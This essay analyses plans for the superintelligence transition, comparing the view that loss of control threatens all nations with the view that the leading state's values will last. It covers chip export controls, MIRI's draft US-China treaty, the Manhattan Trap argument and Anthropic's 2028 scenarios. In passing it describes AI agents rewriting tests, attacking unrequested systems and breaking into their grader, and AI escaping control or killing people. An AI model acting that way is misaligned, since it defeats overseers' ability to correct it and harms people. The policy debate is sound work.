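# Loss of control or democratic values: how plans for the AI transition rank the stakes, and what follows for China

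## The two dangers, and why their order matters

Governments, companies and researchers have begun to write plans for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Some plans would have the United States seek an agreement with China to slow down, while others would have it get as far ahead as it can and stay there. Part of this difference comes from views about China itself, but much of it comes from an earlier choice about which of two dangers to put first: that nobody controls the AI, or that somebody uses control of it to fix one set of values in place for a very long time.

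A superintelligent system could, for example, do the work of a country's chemists, programmers and military planners faster and better than they do. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes a level of AI short of superintelligence as a "country of geniuses in a data center". Superintelligent systems might arrive quickly if AI does much of the building, through a process called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems, which then do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that this process has started across the industry.

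Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to repair a program until it passes a set of tests. A misaligned agent might rewrite the tests instead. Something similar happened on a larger scale in 2026, in what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the "grader" that scored their performance.

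Loss of control is a further step, in which AI systems act against the wishes of their developers and of governments, and nobody can correct or stop them any longer. The 2026 incident did little damage. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If no company or government could remove it, that would be a loss of control.

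Lock-in means fixing a regime or a set of values so firmly that later generations cannot change it. Dictatorships have so far depended on people to watch, arrest and shoot other people. Anthropic argues that this dependence has limited their reach and that powerful AI may end it. A ruling party whose police and army were obedient machines would have no troops who could change sides. Lock-in by a government therefore presupposes that alignment has worked at least well enough for the government's purposes, since the machines have to obey it.

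A country's lead in AI is how long another country takes to match its best systems. If a Chinese company releases a model in September that is as good as an American one from March, the American lead is six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimated in December 2026 that the lead was six or seven months. The question of who leads concerns these two countries because, according to Anthropic, no other country has well-funded, highly talented laboratories trying to build the most advanced AI. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says that American limits on chip sales constrain the Chinese laboratories, so decisions in Washington affect how fast both countries move.

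Few of the people in this dispute deny either danger. Amodei wants "pacing", a deliberate slowing of capability growth to give safety work time to keep up, but in the same essay he also wants the United States to keep its lead. In its paper, Anthropic mostly argues for staying ahead of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), but it acknowledges that a neck-and-neck race would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent safety measures. Stefan Bauschard (2026), one of the critics, attacks Amodei's reasoning about China at length in *The Race to What?* but agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

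The two views disagree about which danger should govern policy when avoiding one conflicts with avoiding the other. The shared-danger view puts loss of control first and holds that it threatens every nation alike. AI Impacts, a research group, illustrates this view with several cities, each straining to drag a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can get one. The cities are racing, but whether any of them has a reason to race depends on what is inside the horse. The leading-state view holds that policy should first settle which state leads, because that state's values will last.

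### Karnofsky's two frames

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described an early version of this split in his 2021 Cold Takes blog post *How to make the best of the most important century?*. He imagined AI that could automate scientific and technological progress, and distinguished a "caution" frame from a "competition" frame for thinking about its arrival.

The caution frame is about how the transition happens. Karnofsky ranked the possible transitions from worst to best. The worst is misaligned AI, which pursues its own objectives and sidelines humanity or drives it extinct. A scramble, which he called "adversarial technological maturity", is slightly better. In a scramble, rival countries hold AI that obeys them and can copy itself without limit, and they try furiously to outgrow one another or go to war. A negotiated division of influence is better still.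 The best transition has enough coordination to put off every irreversible step while people work out together what future they want. He allowed exceptions, since a scramble won by people who deliberately inflict suffering could be worse than misaligned AI.

Karnofsky also listed lock-in, in the form of a permanently entrenched totalitarian regime, among the ways the scramble could end. So people in the caution frame may fear lasting tyranny as much as anyone and still blame the rush more than the identity of the winner. They would therefore try to reduce the rush by building trust between the major powers, opposing hawkish foreign policy, discouraging governments and investors from pouring money into AI, and asking laboratories to think harder before they publish or scale up their research.

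The competition frame is about who makes the decisions. If one country develops such AI first, its government may decide how to regulate an explosion of new technologies, so it matters whether that government is authoritarian, understands the risks, and would use its position to entrench one group. People in this frame may want more investment in AI in less authoritarian countries, or faster progress at laboratories whose leaders they trust. Karnofsky did not think any government looked especially safe from the danger of entrenching one group.

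The same act can therefore help under one frame and harm under the other. A large subsidy that lets American laboratories move faster raises the chance that a democracy makes the crucial decisions, which is good in the competition frame, but it also shortens the time for alignment research and gives Beijing a reason to hurry, which is bad in the caution frame. A voluntary American slowdown gives safety researchers more time but may lose the United States its lead. Karnofsky warned that this dichotomy is a simplification, and his counterexample has turned out to be important. Someone who cares mostly about caution might still want haste now, so that one country gets far enough ahead to slow down later without being overtaken.

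He gave both frames serious weight but expected people to overrate competition. People feel more strongly about helping good people beat bad people than about avoiding an outcome that is bad for everyone, and they are overconfident about who the good people are. Speeding up a favoured country or company is also lucrative and exciting work. And falling behind a frightening rival is easier to imagine than misaligned AI, which is abstract and sounds like science fiction.

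American policy has since moved much as he feared. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an early concern in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI in general narrowed to a concern that China, as an authoritarian state, might develop it first, and this shaped the chip restrictions of October 2022. The White House later titled its AI plan "Winning the Race", as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* points out. None of this shows that the competition frame is wrong, because Karnofsky's reasons explain why people would find it attractive whether or not it was correct.

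Karnofsky's emphasis has shifted somewhat. He now works at Anthropic, where his wife is a co-founder and president, so he has a stake in how people judge the company's strategy. In an interview recorded in July 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he called an American lead a "legit" goal and said it might make it easier to reach a deal to stop racing. He said he would not be excited about a lead meant to crush everyone else and give the world American values. He had wondered whether the United States should instead announce that it wants to get through the transition without large changes in the balance of power.

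### What a ranking contains

The claim that one danger "comes first" combines three separate judgments: how likely each danger is, how bad it would be, and how much policy can do about it. People who agree on two of these can still favor opposite policies because they disagree on the third.

Karnofsky thought the choice between his frames depended mostly on how hard alignment is likely to be. People who expect it to be very hard tend towards caution, because whoever builds the AI in a hurry would lose control of it, while people who expect it to be easy tend towards competition, because the winner would get what it wants from its AI. He cited an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Their estimates of the chance that alignment problems drastically reduce the value of the future ranged from below 5 percent to above 95 percent, with answers everywhere in between.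 The survey predates today's systems, but it shows that even specialists disagreed widely.

The probability of lock-in by a rival is harder to state because the rival would have to take the lead, keep control of its AI, turn the lead into power over others, and make that power last. Bauschard asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a marginal advantage in AI models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. He adds that if AI grows powerful enough to make those other factors irrelevant, it is unclear why the United States should expect to control it either. This seems right as far as it goes, because the more powerful one assumes AI to be, the more a lead is worth and the less safe it is to assume that anyone will stay in control of it. But the argument does not show that the two dangers are equally likely,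 and someone who is confident about alignment can accept it and still worry mainly about the rival.

How bad each outcome would be is a separate question. Extinction would end everything people value, whereas a lasting tyranny would leave people alive, which is roughly why Karnofsky put misaligned AI at the bottom of his list. But a race depends on a narrower comparison, between the world a Chinese lead would produce and the world an American lead would produce, and people disagree about how different those worlds would be.

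The ranking also depends on tractability, the extent to which any policy can change the danger. Suppose the best available policy would cut the chance of one danger from 20 percent to 19 and the chance of another from 5 percent to 1. If the two are equally bad, the less likely one deserves the effort. Views differ widely on how tractable the risks of AI are. In his second essay on pacing, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei holds that the right choices can make these risks "very small". Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if it is true. Karnofsky says that if everyone who feared the technology left the industry, progress would slow only slightly, because many developers do not want to slow down at all.

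Policies against a Chinese lead face the same kind of doubt. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American controls on chips and hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI further.

### One policy under two rankings: chip export controls

Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* traces their uneven history. The United States imposed sweeping restrictions in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. In late 2025 President Trump allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to ship its H200, a powerful chip though not its best, and between December 2025 and May 2026 his administration approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies. The United States tightened the controls again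 in November 2026 with a rule that requires foreign data centres to get a licence before renting significant Nvidia computing power to Chinese firms. Such rentals supply an estimated 24 percent of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

The leading-state view directly supports export controls on chips. Anthropic argues that chips are the input China lacks, and that better algorithms cannot replace them because finding those algorithms also takes computing power. It says closing loopholes in the controls could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, during which democracies would set the rules for the technology. When the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American models in some respects at lower cost, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this did not undermine the case for the controls,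 which he called more important than before.

A person who puts loss of control first has to ask instead whether export controls make it more or less likely that both countries slow down when they need to. On this question the policy has a drawback that hardly matters to someone who puts democratic values first. Amodei's pacing plan of September 2026 called for eventual coordination with China and also for a ban on selling it powerful chips. Alina Maria Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the gap. These reactions are weak evidence of what Beijing would do without the chip restrictions. A ministry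 whose companies are losing access to chips would complain in any case, and it gave no sign in its statement that it would have joined a slowdown if the chips had kept coming.

Some cautious people also support the controls. Mowshowitz, in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about them, though he doubts that an aggressively adversarial framing leads to good outcomes and criticises Amodei for affirming a commitment to racing. The argument that a lead now would allow more caution later also supports the controls, and Anthropic uses it when it says that safety talks with China go best from a position of strength.

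Even when people who rank the two dangers differently support the same policy, they disagree about when to give it up. Suppose Beijing offered to slow its AI development and allow inspections in exchange for chips. Someone who fears loss of control most would have good reason to consider the offer, provided the inspections worked. Someone who cares most about which state leads would see selling the chips as a risk to the lead the controls were meant to protect.

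## The view that losing control threatens both nations alike

People who believe that losing control of AI threatens both nations alike would welcome a Chinese slowdown checked by inspectors, because they think it would protect Americans about as well as an American one. The best-known advocates of this view work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that has studied the risks of advanced AI for about two decades. In 2025 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that if any group builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", humanity will go extinct. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by four of their colleagues and published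 later that year, starts from this claim and sets out a draft treaty between the United States and China.

The argument begins with how developers make AI. They use an automated training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well, rather than programming its behaviour line by line. Nobody can yet read the weights to learn why a model made a particular choice, or edit them to give it a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still get today's models to give answers their developers forbid, and that models cheat on tasks and lie despite developers' efforts to prevent it. They expect a superintelligence to be much harder to align, partly because the hardest problems would appear only in systems so powerful that humanity could not recover from a mistake and learn from it. Such a system might kill people to stop them from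 building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that does not include human survival.

None of this depends on the developer's country. Chinese and American laboratories train their models in much the same way, and engineers in a democracy are no better at interpreting a model's weights. If developers cannot control a system, their government cannot use it to defend its territory or spread its values, so winning the race to build it would be worthless. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft treaty accordingly describes superintelligence as a threat to the security of every state, no matter where it is built.

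In an ordinary arms race, a country becomes safer by building missiles while its rival holds back, but if MIRI is right, building superintelligence would destroy both countries even if only one of them did it. The United States should therefore value Chinese restraint as highly as its own. As long as American laboratories are ahead, they are the more likely source of the disaster.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, reaches a similar conclusion by asking where governments' interests conflict. He expects little cooperation on cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and fake videos, because governments use these against one another. But no government wants to lose power to machines. If Chinese researchers found a way to stop AI from wanting to take over, Hinton argues, China would gladly tell the Americans. He compares this to US-Soviet cooperation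 to avoid nuclear war. His claim is more modest than MIRI's, since it requires only that a takeover be a real possibility. It also supports sharing safety methods better than it supports a halt, because a government loses little by telling a rival how to keep AI obedient but gives up something it wants if it stops building.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used this reasoning against the "entente" that Amodei proposed in 2024, a coalition of democracies that would scale up AI quickly and deny its adversaries chips to gain a clear advantage over them. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) argued that this would harm American national security whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences, because in a race with China "the only winners will be machines". He called it a suicide race and recommended "tool AI" instead, systems that do useful work while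 people stay in control. People can accept his argument without thinking better of the CCP, so it directly challenges those who support the entente because they fear Chinese rule.

### The strong and weak forms

The view that losing control threatens both nations has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, the builder's nationality is irrelevant because nobody could control a superintelligence built with anything like present methods. In the weak form, a careful builder might keep control, and it might matter a good deal who that builder is, but racing makes failure more likely for everyone by leaving less time for safety work.

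Under the strong form, development would halt until researchers have solved alignment, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. The weak form allows milder measures. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan, published that July, for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, in which companies in several countries would keep building towards superintelligence, but over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the CCP, wants a more modest agreement with China, covering basic inspections and safety standards, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

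Scher and colleagues believe something close to the strong form, but their case for a treaty doesn't depend on it. They say many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent. They argue that this is already unacceptable, since the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

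That comparison leaves out competition between governments. When a regulator refuses to license a reactor, no rival government gains by building it. If the chance of extinction is 10 percent, there is up to a 90 percent chance that some person or government will control a superintelligence, and then it matters which one. The 10 percent figure is therefore a good reason for a halt that binds everybody, but a much weaker reason for the United States to halt alone, and it does not show that nationality is irrelevant. Scher and colleagues agree that a lone American halt would achieve little, because the American lead is so short.

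### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, defend the weak form without taking a position on how likely loss of control is. They oppose a US crash programme to build superintelligence, like the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. They grant the assumptions of the programme's supporters and argue that, if these are true, it is a mistake.

They find two assumptions. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive advantage, meaning enough technological superiority to overpower all rivals. For this to happen, the capability must arrive too suddenly for other countries to match it or interfere, and it must be able to defeat nuclear deterrence, the threat that a country under attack will destroy the attacker's cities in return. The other assumption is that governments act rationally, put their own survival first, and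 understand what superintelligence could do.

The first danger is war. If China's leaders accept these assumptions and see an American project approaching success, they would expect to lose their nuclear deterrent permanently and so have a reason to attack while it still works. They might launch cyberattacks, bomb data centres and chip factories, or even use a small nuclear weapon, betting that the United States would not answer with all-out nuclear war.

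Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack an American project to build superintelligence. China might not understand the importance of superintelligence, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to. The project might stay secret, but it would need enormous data centres and many well-known researchers, and Soviet spies infiltrated even the Manhattan Project. Or China might not attack because it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety. Better security does not solve the problem either. If Chinese spies can steal the model, the American lead disappears, and if they cannot, China has more reason to attack.

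This part of the argument shows that China would have a motive to attack, but not that an attack is likely. A strike on American soil could lead to the nuclear war that Chinese leaders most want to avoid. China also officially promises never to use nuclear weapons first, though Katzke and Futerman note that its recent build-up has cast doubt on the promise. They also cite a war game in which countries that had fallen behind regularly turned to military force, but this is weak evidence about real governments because the players in such a game risk nothing.

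If the United States gets through this stage without a war, it then faces the danger of losing control of its own AI. A system powerful enough to give it a decisive advantage over every foreign army could also defeat the American one, so losing control of it would be a catastrophe. Losing control would also be more likely, because the system would have to improve very fast to outpace every rival, probably through recursive self-improvement. Methods that kept a weaker version in check might then fail on a much stronger one before anyone could replace them. The race also pulls researchers and computing power away from safety.

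The last danger would remain even if the United States kept control of the system. The few people who directed it, perhaps a company's leaders or part of the security establishment, would have a decisive advantage over Congress, the courts and the rest of the armed forces, which would make a coup much easier. A project built quickly and in secret would also leave the public no chance to set limits beforehand. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese dominance as long as the United States stays a liberal democracy, but they worry that winning the race would end that democracy.

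The three dangers come one after another, so the chance of getting past them all is found by multiplying the chances of getting past each. If the United States had, for illustration, an 80 percent chance of getting past each one, it would have only about a 51 percent chance of getting past all three. Someone can therefore be fairly optimistic about every stage and still think the whole project has about an even chance of going badly.

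From these dangers Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a "trust dilemma", a situation in which each would rather hold back provided the other does too. They illustrate it with made-up payoffs, where a higher number is better:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | Both get 10 | United States gets 0, China gets 2 |
| **United States races** | United States gets 2, China gets 0 | Both get 1 |

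If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by holding back and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. So each country's best choice is to copy the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, the model many supporters of a race have in mind, each side instead does better by racing whatever the other does.

The payoffs also determine how much trust the countries need. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *q* exceeds 1/9. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

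But the result depends heavily on the value of 2 given to racing alone. If a government thinks racing alone is worth 9, it needs to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival will hold back before holding back itself makes sense. If it thinks racing alone is worth 12, it will race whatever the rival does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Governments that expect to control their AI, doubt that anyone would attack them, and trust their own institutions will put a high value on racing alone. Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore only as strong as their case that all three dangers are serious. It also has little force against people who want an American lead for other reasons, such as setting technical standards, and never assumed that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can seek a general technological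 lead without racing to superintelligence.

They also show how a government that understands the danger could race anyway. In their example, the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it refrains, it sees a 20 percent chance that China builds one, and it considers any such outcome as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will build the system and accept the 10 percent risk. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* calls this the "suicide region", where both capitals know that the technology is unsafe but fear even more that the other side will get it first. A treaty with inspections and penalties good enough to bring the 20 percent below 10 would make restraint the better choice for the United States.

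### A halt that binds both sides

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted is meant to give both governments that kind of assurance. Neither country could allow a developer to train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and a joint technical body could pause the run if the results alarmed it. Both countries would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. An executive council, initially made up of only the two countries, would make decisions unanimously.

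The treaty is designed for two governments that distrust each other. Either could ask for short-notice inspections and use its own intelligence services to look for cheating. The technical body would protect whistleblowers. A country would have to give a year's notice before leaving, during which the others could make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

Export controls would also continue, but the two countries would use them together against states that refused to join the treaty. If those controls and other penalties failed, members could, as a last resort, attack a facility developing superintelligence with cyber or military operations. The book's website has a similar text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose writers say they are not policymakers and offer it as an illustration.

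Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, because a limit on computing power would not work for long on its own. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need anyone's approval. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so Scher and colleagues think interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work could detect most violations.

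They acknowledge that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI and many of the benefits of better models, that inspections might leak secrets, and that a government could misuse its new powers to monitor chips and researchers. The limit on computing power for training is also low. By one estimate that MIRI cites, developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times the permitted amount by 2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train new ones on that scale.

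Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about how much countries would have to give up to allow inspection. They argue that arms control works best when inspectors can tell a weapon from civilian technology and the economy does not depend on the weapon, and they expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions. This is doubtful because MIRI, to be confident of stopping superintelligence, sets a ceiling that would also stop the training of ordinary commercial models, in which companies and armies have a large stake. Governments might still accept the ceiling if they were frightened enough, but agreement would be harder to reach than Katzke and Futerman suggest.

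Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, also wants a ban that covers every country. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) writes that no country has an interest in anyone, "including itself", developing the technology. He proposes that the United States prohibit superintelligence at home, make it policy to prevent it everywhere, and join other countries in a "trust but verify" agreement. Some people say that rivalry with China rules this out. Miotti replies that sceptics once said the same about nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The comparison gives some hope that inspections could work, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the United States, China and three other countries keep their nuclear weapons, whereas Miotti is asking the leading countries to give up superintelligence themselves.

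In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that takes a similar approach. According to their short summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency has written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere. Casar said the aim was that "no one, anywhere" should build AI too powerful for people to control, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

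Unlike MIRI's treaty, the bill would stop American companies before China had agreed to anything. Casar acknowledged, according to Roll Call, that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. MIRI's estimate that a lone American pause would buy only about six months partly supports them. The pause might still be worth having if it helped bring China into negotiations, which Sanders has also called for. His office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, issued in May before Trump met Xi Jinping, urged progress towards a treaty. Sanders later compared the task to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan, a conservative, negotiated with the communist Mikhail Gorbachev. The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial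 superintelligence* (2026).

### If control is achievable

If researchers found a way to align a superintelligence, the strong form would be false, because a government could use the system for its own purposes and it would matter which government had it. The weak form would still hold if the method took time and care to apply, since a race would make mistakes more likely.

Some AI companies hope to solve alignment by having AI systems do the research. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work but call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble". Early systems may not be clever enough, and more capable ones would bring the danger closer. People would also have to trust research done by systems that might be misaligned. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher added that beating China would leave only a couple of months for the work.

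This is a good reply to supporters of racing, because their plan works only if the country they want to win can solve alignment quickly. It is weaker against someone who already has good evidence that alignment is going well, and people disagree about whether such evidence exists.

Scher and colleagues add that a halt would be worthwhile even if alignment were easy, because an aligned superintelligence built today might leave power with "perhaps 1-10 individuals" and make authoritarian lock-in possible. They may be right, but this is a separate argument about who would control the AI, and it cannot support the claim that nobody could control it.

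### If one government does not believe in the danger

Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as Roll Call reports. A government that saw no great value in superintelligence would cause little trouble, because it would not be racing. The difficult case is a government that wants superintelligence and thinks it can control the technology. In the payoffs above, such a government values racing alone at more than 10, so if an inspection confirmed that its rival had stopped, it would only learn that it could race unopposed.

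MIRI and its allies have several replies. MIRI suggests that a near miss, public pressure or better understanding among policymakers could change beliefs quickly and bring political will sooner than people expect. Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* points out that states with very different world views have cooperated before, for example to protect the ozone layer. But those states had first accepted that the threat was real, a step still missing here. Scher and colleagues also think a government might support a halt for other reasons, such as fear of mass unemployment or war.

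Katzke and Futerman argue that even a government with complete faith in its engineers has reason to hold back, because its rivals may attack rather than let it gain a decisive advantage. They think that once leaders understand this, the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough". MIRI is less willing to rely on this, so its treaty permits force. Force is a plausible threat against a small state, but China and the United States are the two countries that matter most, and an attack on either one's data centres could start the great-power war that Katzke and Futerman want to prevent.

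MIRI therefore proposes starting with steps that do not require agreement about extinction. The two governments would promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, start tracking their own chips, open secure channels between senior officials, and warn each other before major training runs. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a popular version of the Manhattan Trap argument, likewise recommends starting with talks between officials and technical experts. Neither government would give up much by taking these steps, and each would learn how seriously the other takes the danger, which it badly needs to know.

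## The view that the leading state will decide which values last

People who worry most about which country leads in AI usually expect companies to keep enough control of their systems for a government to use them. They reason that a country with a big enough lead could use obedient AI to dominate other countries militarily and economically. If that country were a dictatorship, AI could also replace its police and soldiers, leaving nobody inside or outside the country able to overthrow its rulers. Their rule could then become permanent and spread. A slowdown checked by inspectors would not settle who leads afterwards, so people who hold this view do not see it as a substitute for winning.

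### Aschenbrenner's case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to mean billions of automated scientists and engineers, and thought they could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He wrote that countries that have superintelligence would "wield complete dominance over those who don't".

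Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition led by the United States defeated it in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts this down to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, sensors and early stealth aircraft. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

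The comparison depends on how much AI speeds up military progress. If progress runs ten times faster than normal, a two-year lead equals 20 years of normal progress, about the gap between the two sides in the Gulf War. ChinaTalk estimated an American lead of six or seven months, which would equal only five or six years. Aschenbrenner thinks even a few months could be enough if AI improves itself very quickly, since one side might have superhuman hackers while the other had roughly human-level ones. But an army also has to build its new weapons and learn to use them. He expects robots to build the factories, so the robots would also have to be ready in time.

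China also has nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, because better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage the weapons, and missile defences would stop whatever was left. He points out that Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99 percent of some 300 missiles from Iran. In a nuclear war, however, the remaining three missiles could destroy three cities. The claim that superintelligence could defeat a deterrent is the most speculative part of his argument, and military dominance over a nuclear power depends on it.

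At home, Aschenbrenner argues, a dictator with such power could program robot police and soldiers to obey him perfectly, use AI to watch every citizen for signs of dissent, and expose disloyal officials with near-perfect lie detectors. No past dictatorship was permanent, but superintelligence could remove almost every threat that brought down earlier dictators.

Aschenbrenner says he believes in freedom and democracy because "I don't know what the right values are", and open societies let people experiment and correct their mistakes. Someone who dislikes much about the United States could accept this argument. But it counts equally against an American government that used superintelligence to crush its opponents, and Aschenbrenner offers little more than a hope that Americans will resist the temptation.

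He also admits that he does not know what the CCP intends, and that it might leave other countries alone. But he does not want to take the risk, given its mass detention of Uyghurs, its suppression of Hong Kong and its designs on Taiwan. His argument therefore requires only a serious chance that the party would abuse a decisive advantage.

In 2024 many people thought China was too far behind to matter. Aschenbrenner replied that China could probably make good enough chips in large numbers within a few years, and that in a decade it had built about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He also thought it could steal algorithms or finished models from American laboratories with poor security, so he considered better laboratory security the most urgent task.

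### An alliance of democracies, and millions of chips

Amodei emphasized chips more. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed the entente of democracies that Tegmark called a suicide race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes it as a "carrot and stick" plan, and says Amodei credited it to a draft from RAND, an American research institute. Authoritarian countries that became liberal democracies would share in the economic benefits, and the rest would face a superior military equipped with AI. On this account, the plan requires far more of Beijing than restraint, because the CCP would have to give up its monopoly on power.

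Amodei had a narrower aim in his early 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars to build, and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that American companies would certainly have the chips. If Chinese companies got them too, the world would be "bipolar", with powerful AI in both countries. Otherwise only the United States and its allies would have such AI, and the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while.

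Amodei did not expect a bipolar world to stay balanced. Even if both sides had equally good AI, China might devote more talent and money to military uses, and its large industrial base could then help it take a commanding lead. In a unipolar world, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help to build better AI. He presented this only as a possibility. He added that the goal was to stop China from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should enjoy the scientific and medical benefits of AI.

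Two observations led him to think that export controls could decide the matter. When a discovery makes training cheaper, companies spend the savings on a smarter model, so they do not need fewer chips. And smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but would struggle to hide ten or a hundred billion dollars' worth. The second observation does not apply to chips that China obtains legally, such as those the Trump administration has since approved.

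404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* argues that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one are not the only two options, though its writer would reluctantly pick the American one. Amodei's essay does not consider a bipolar world in which the two countries agree on limits, which is what MIRI's treaty is meant to create.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

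In May 2026 Anthropic used this reasoning to advise American policymakers. Its paper describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expects AI to be transforming the economy and society.

In the good version, Washington has closed the loopholes in its export controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so when an American company makes a large advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Security experts use the best models to fix flaws in software before Chinese hackers can exploit them, and the American advantage deters aggression. Chinese AI firms sell mainly to a small group of autocracies. Other countries join the American side because it is ahead, and their support gives it more customers and more influence over the rules. Beijing also has a reason to cooperate.

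In the bad version, Washington has left the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. The CCP deploys them in the economy and the armed forces faster than the United States deploys its own. Chinese hackers get into critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread, especially in poorer countries, because they offer slightly worse AI at a much lower price.

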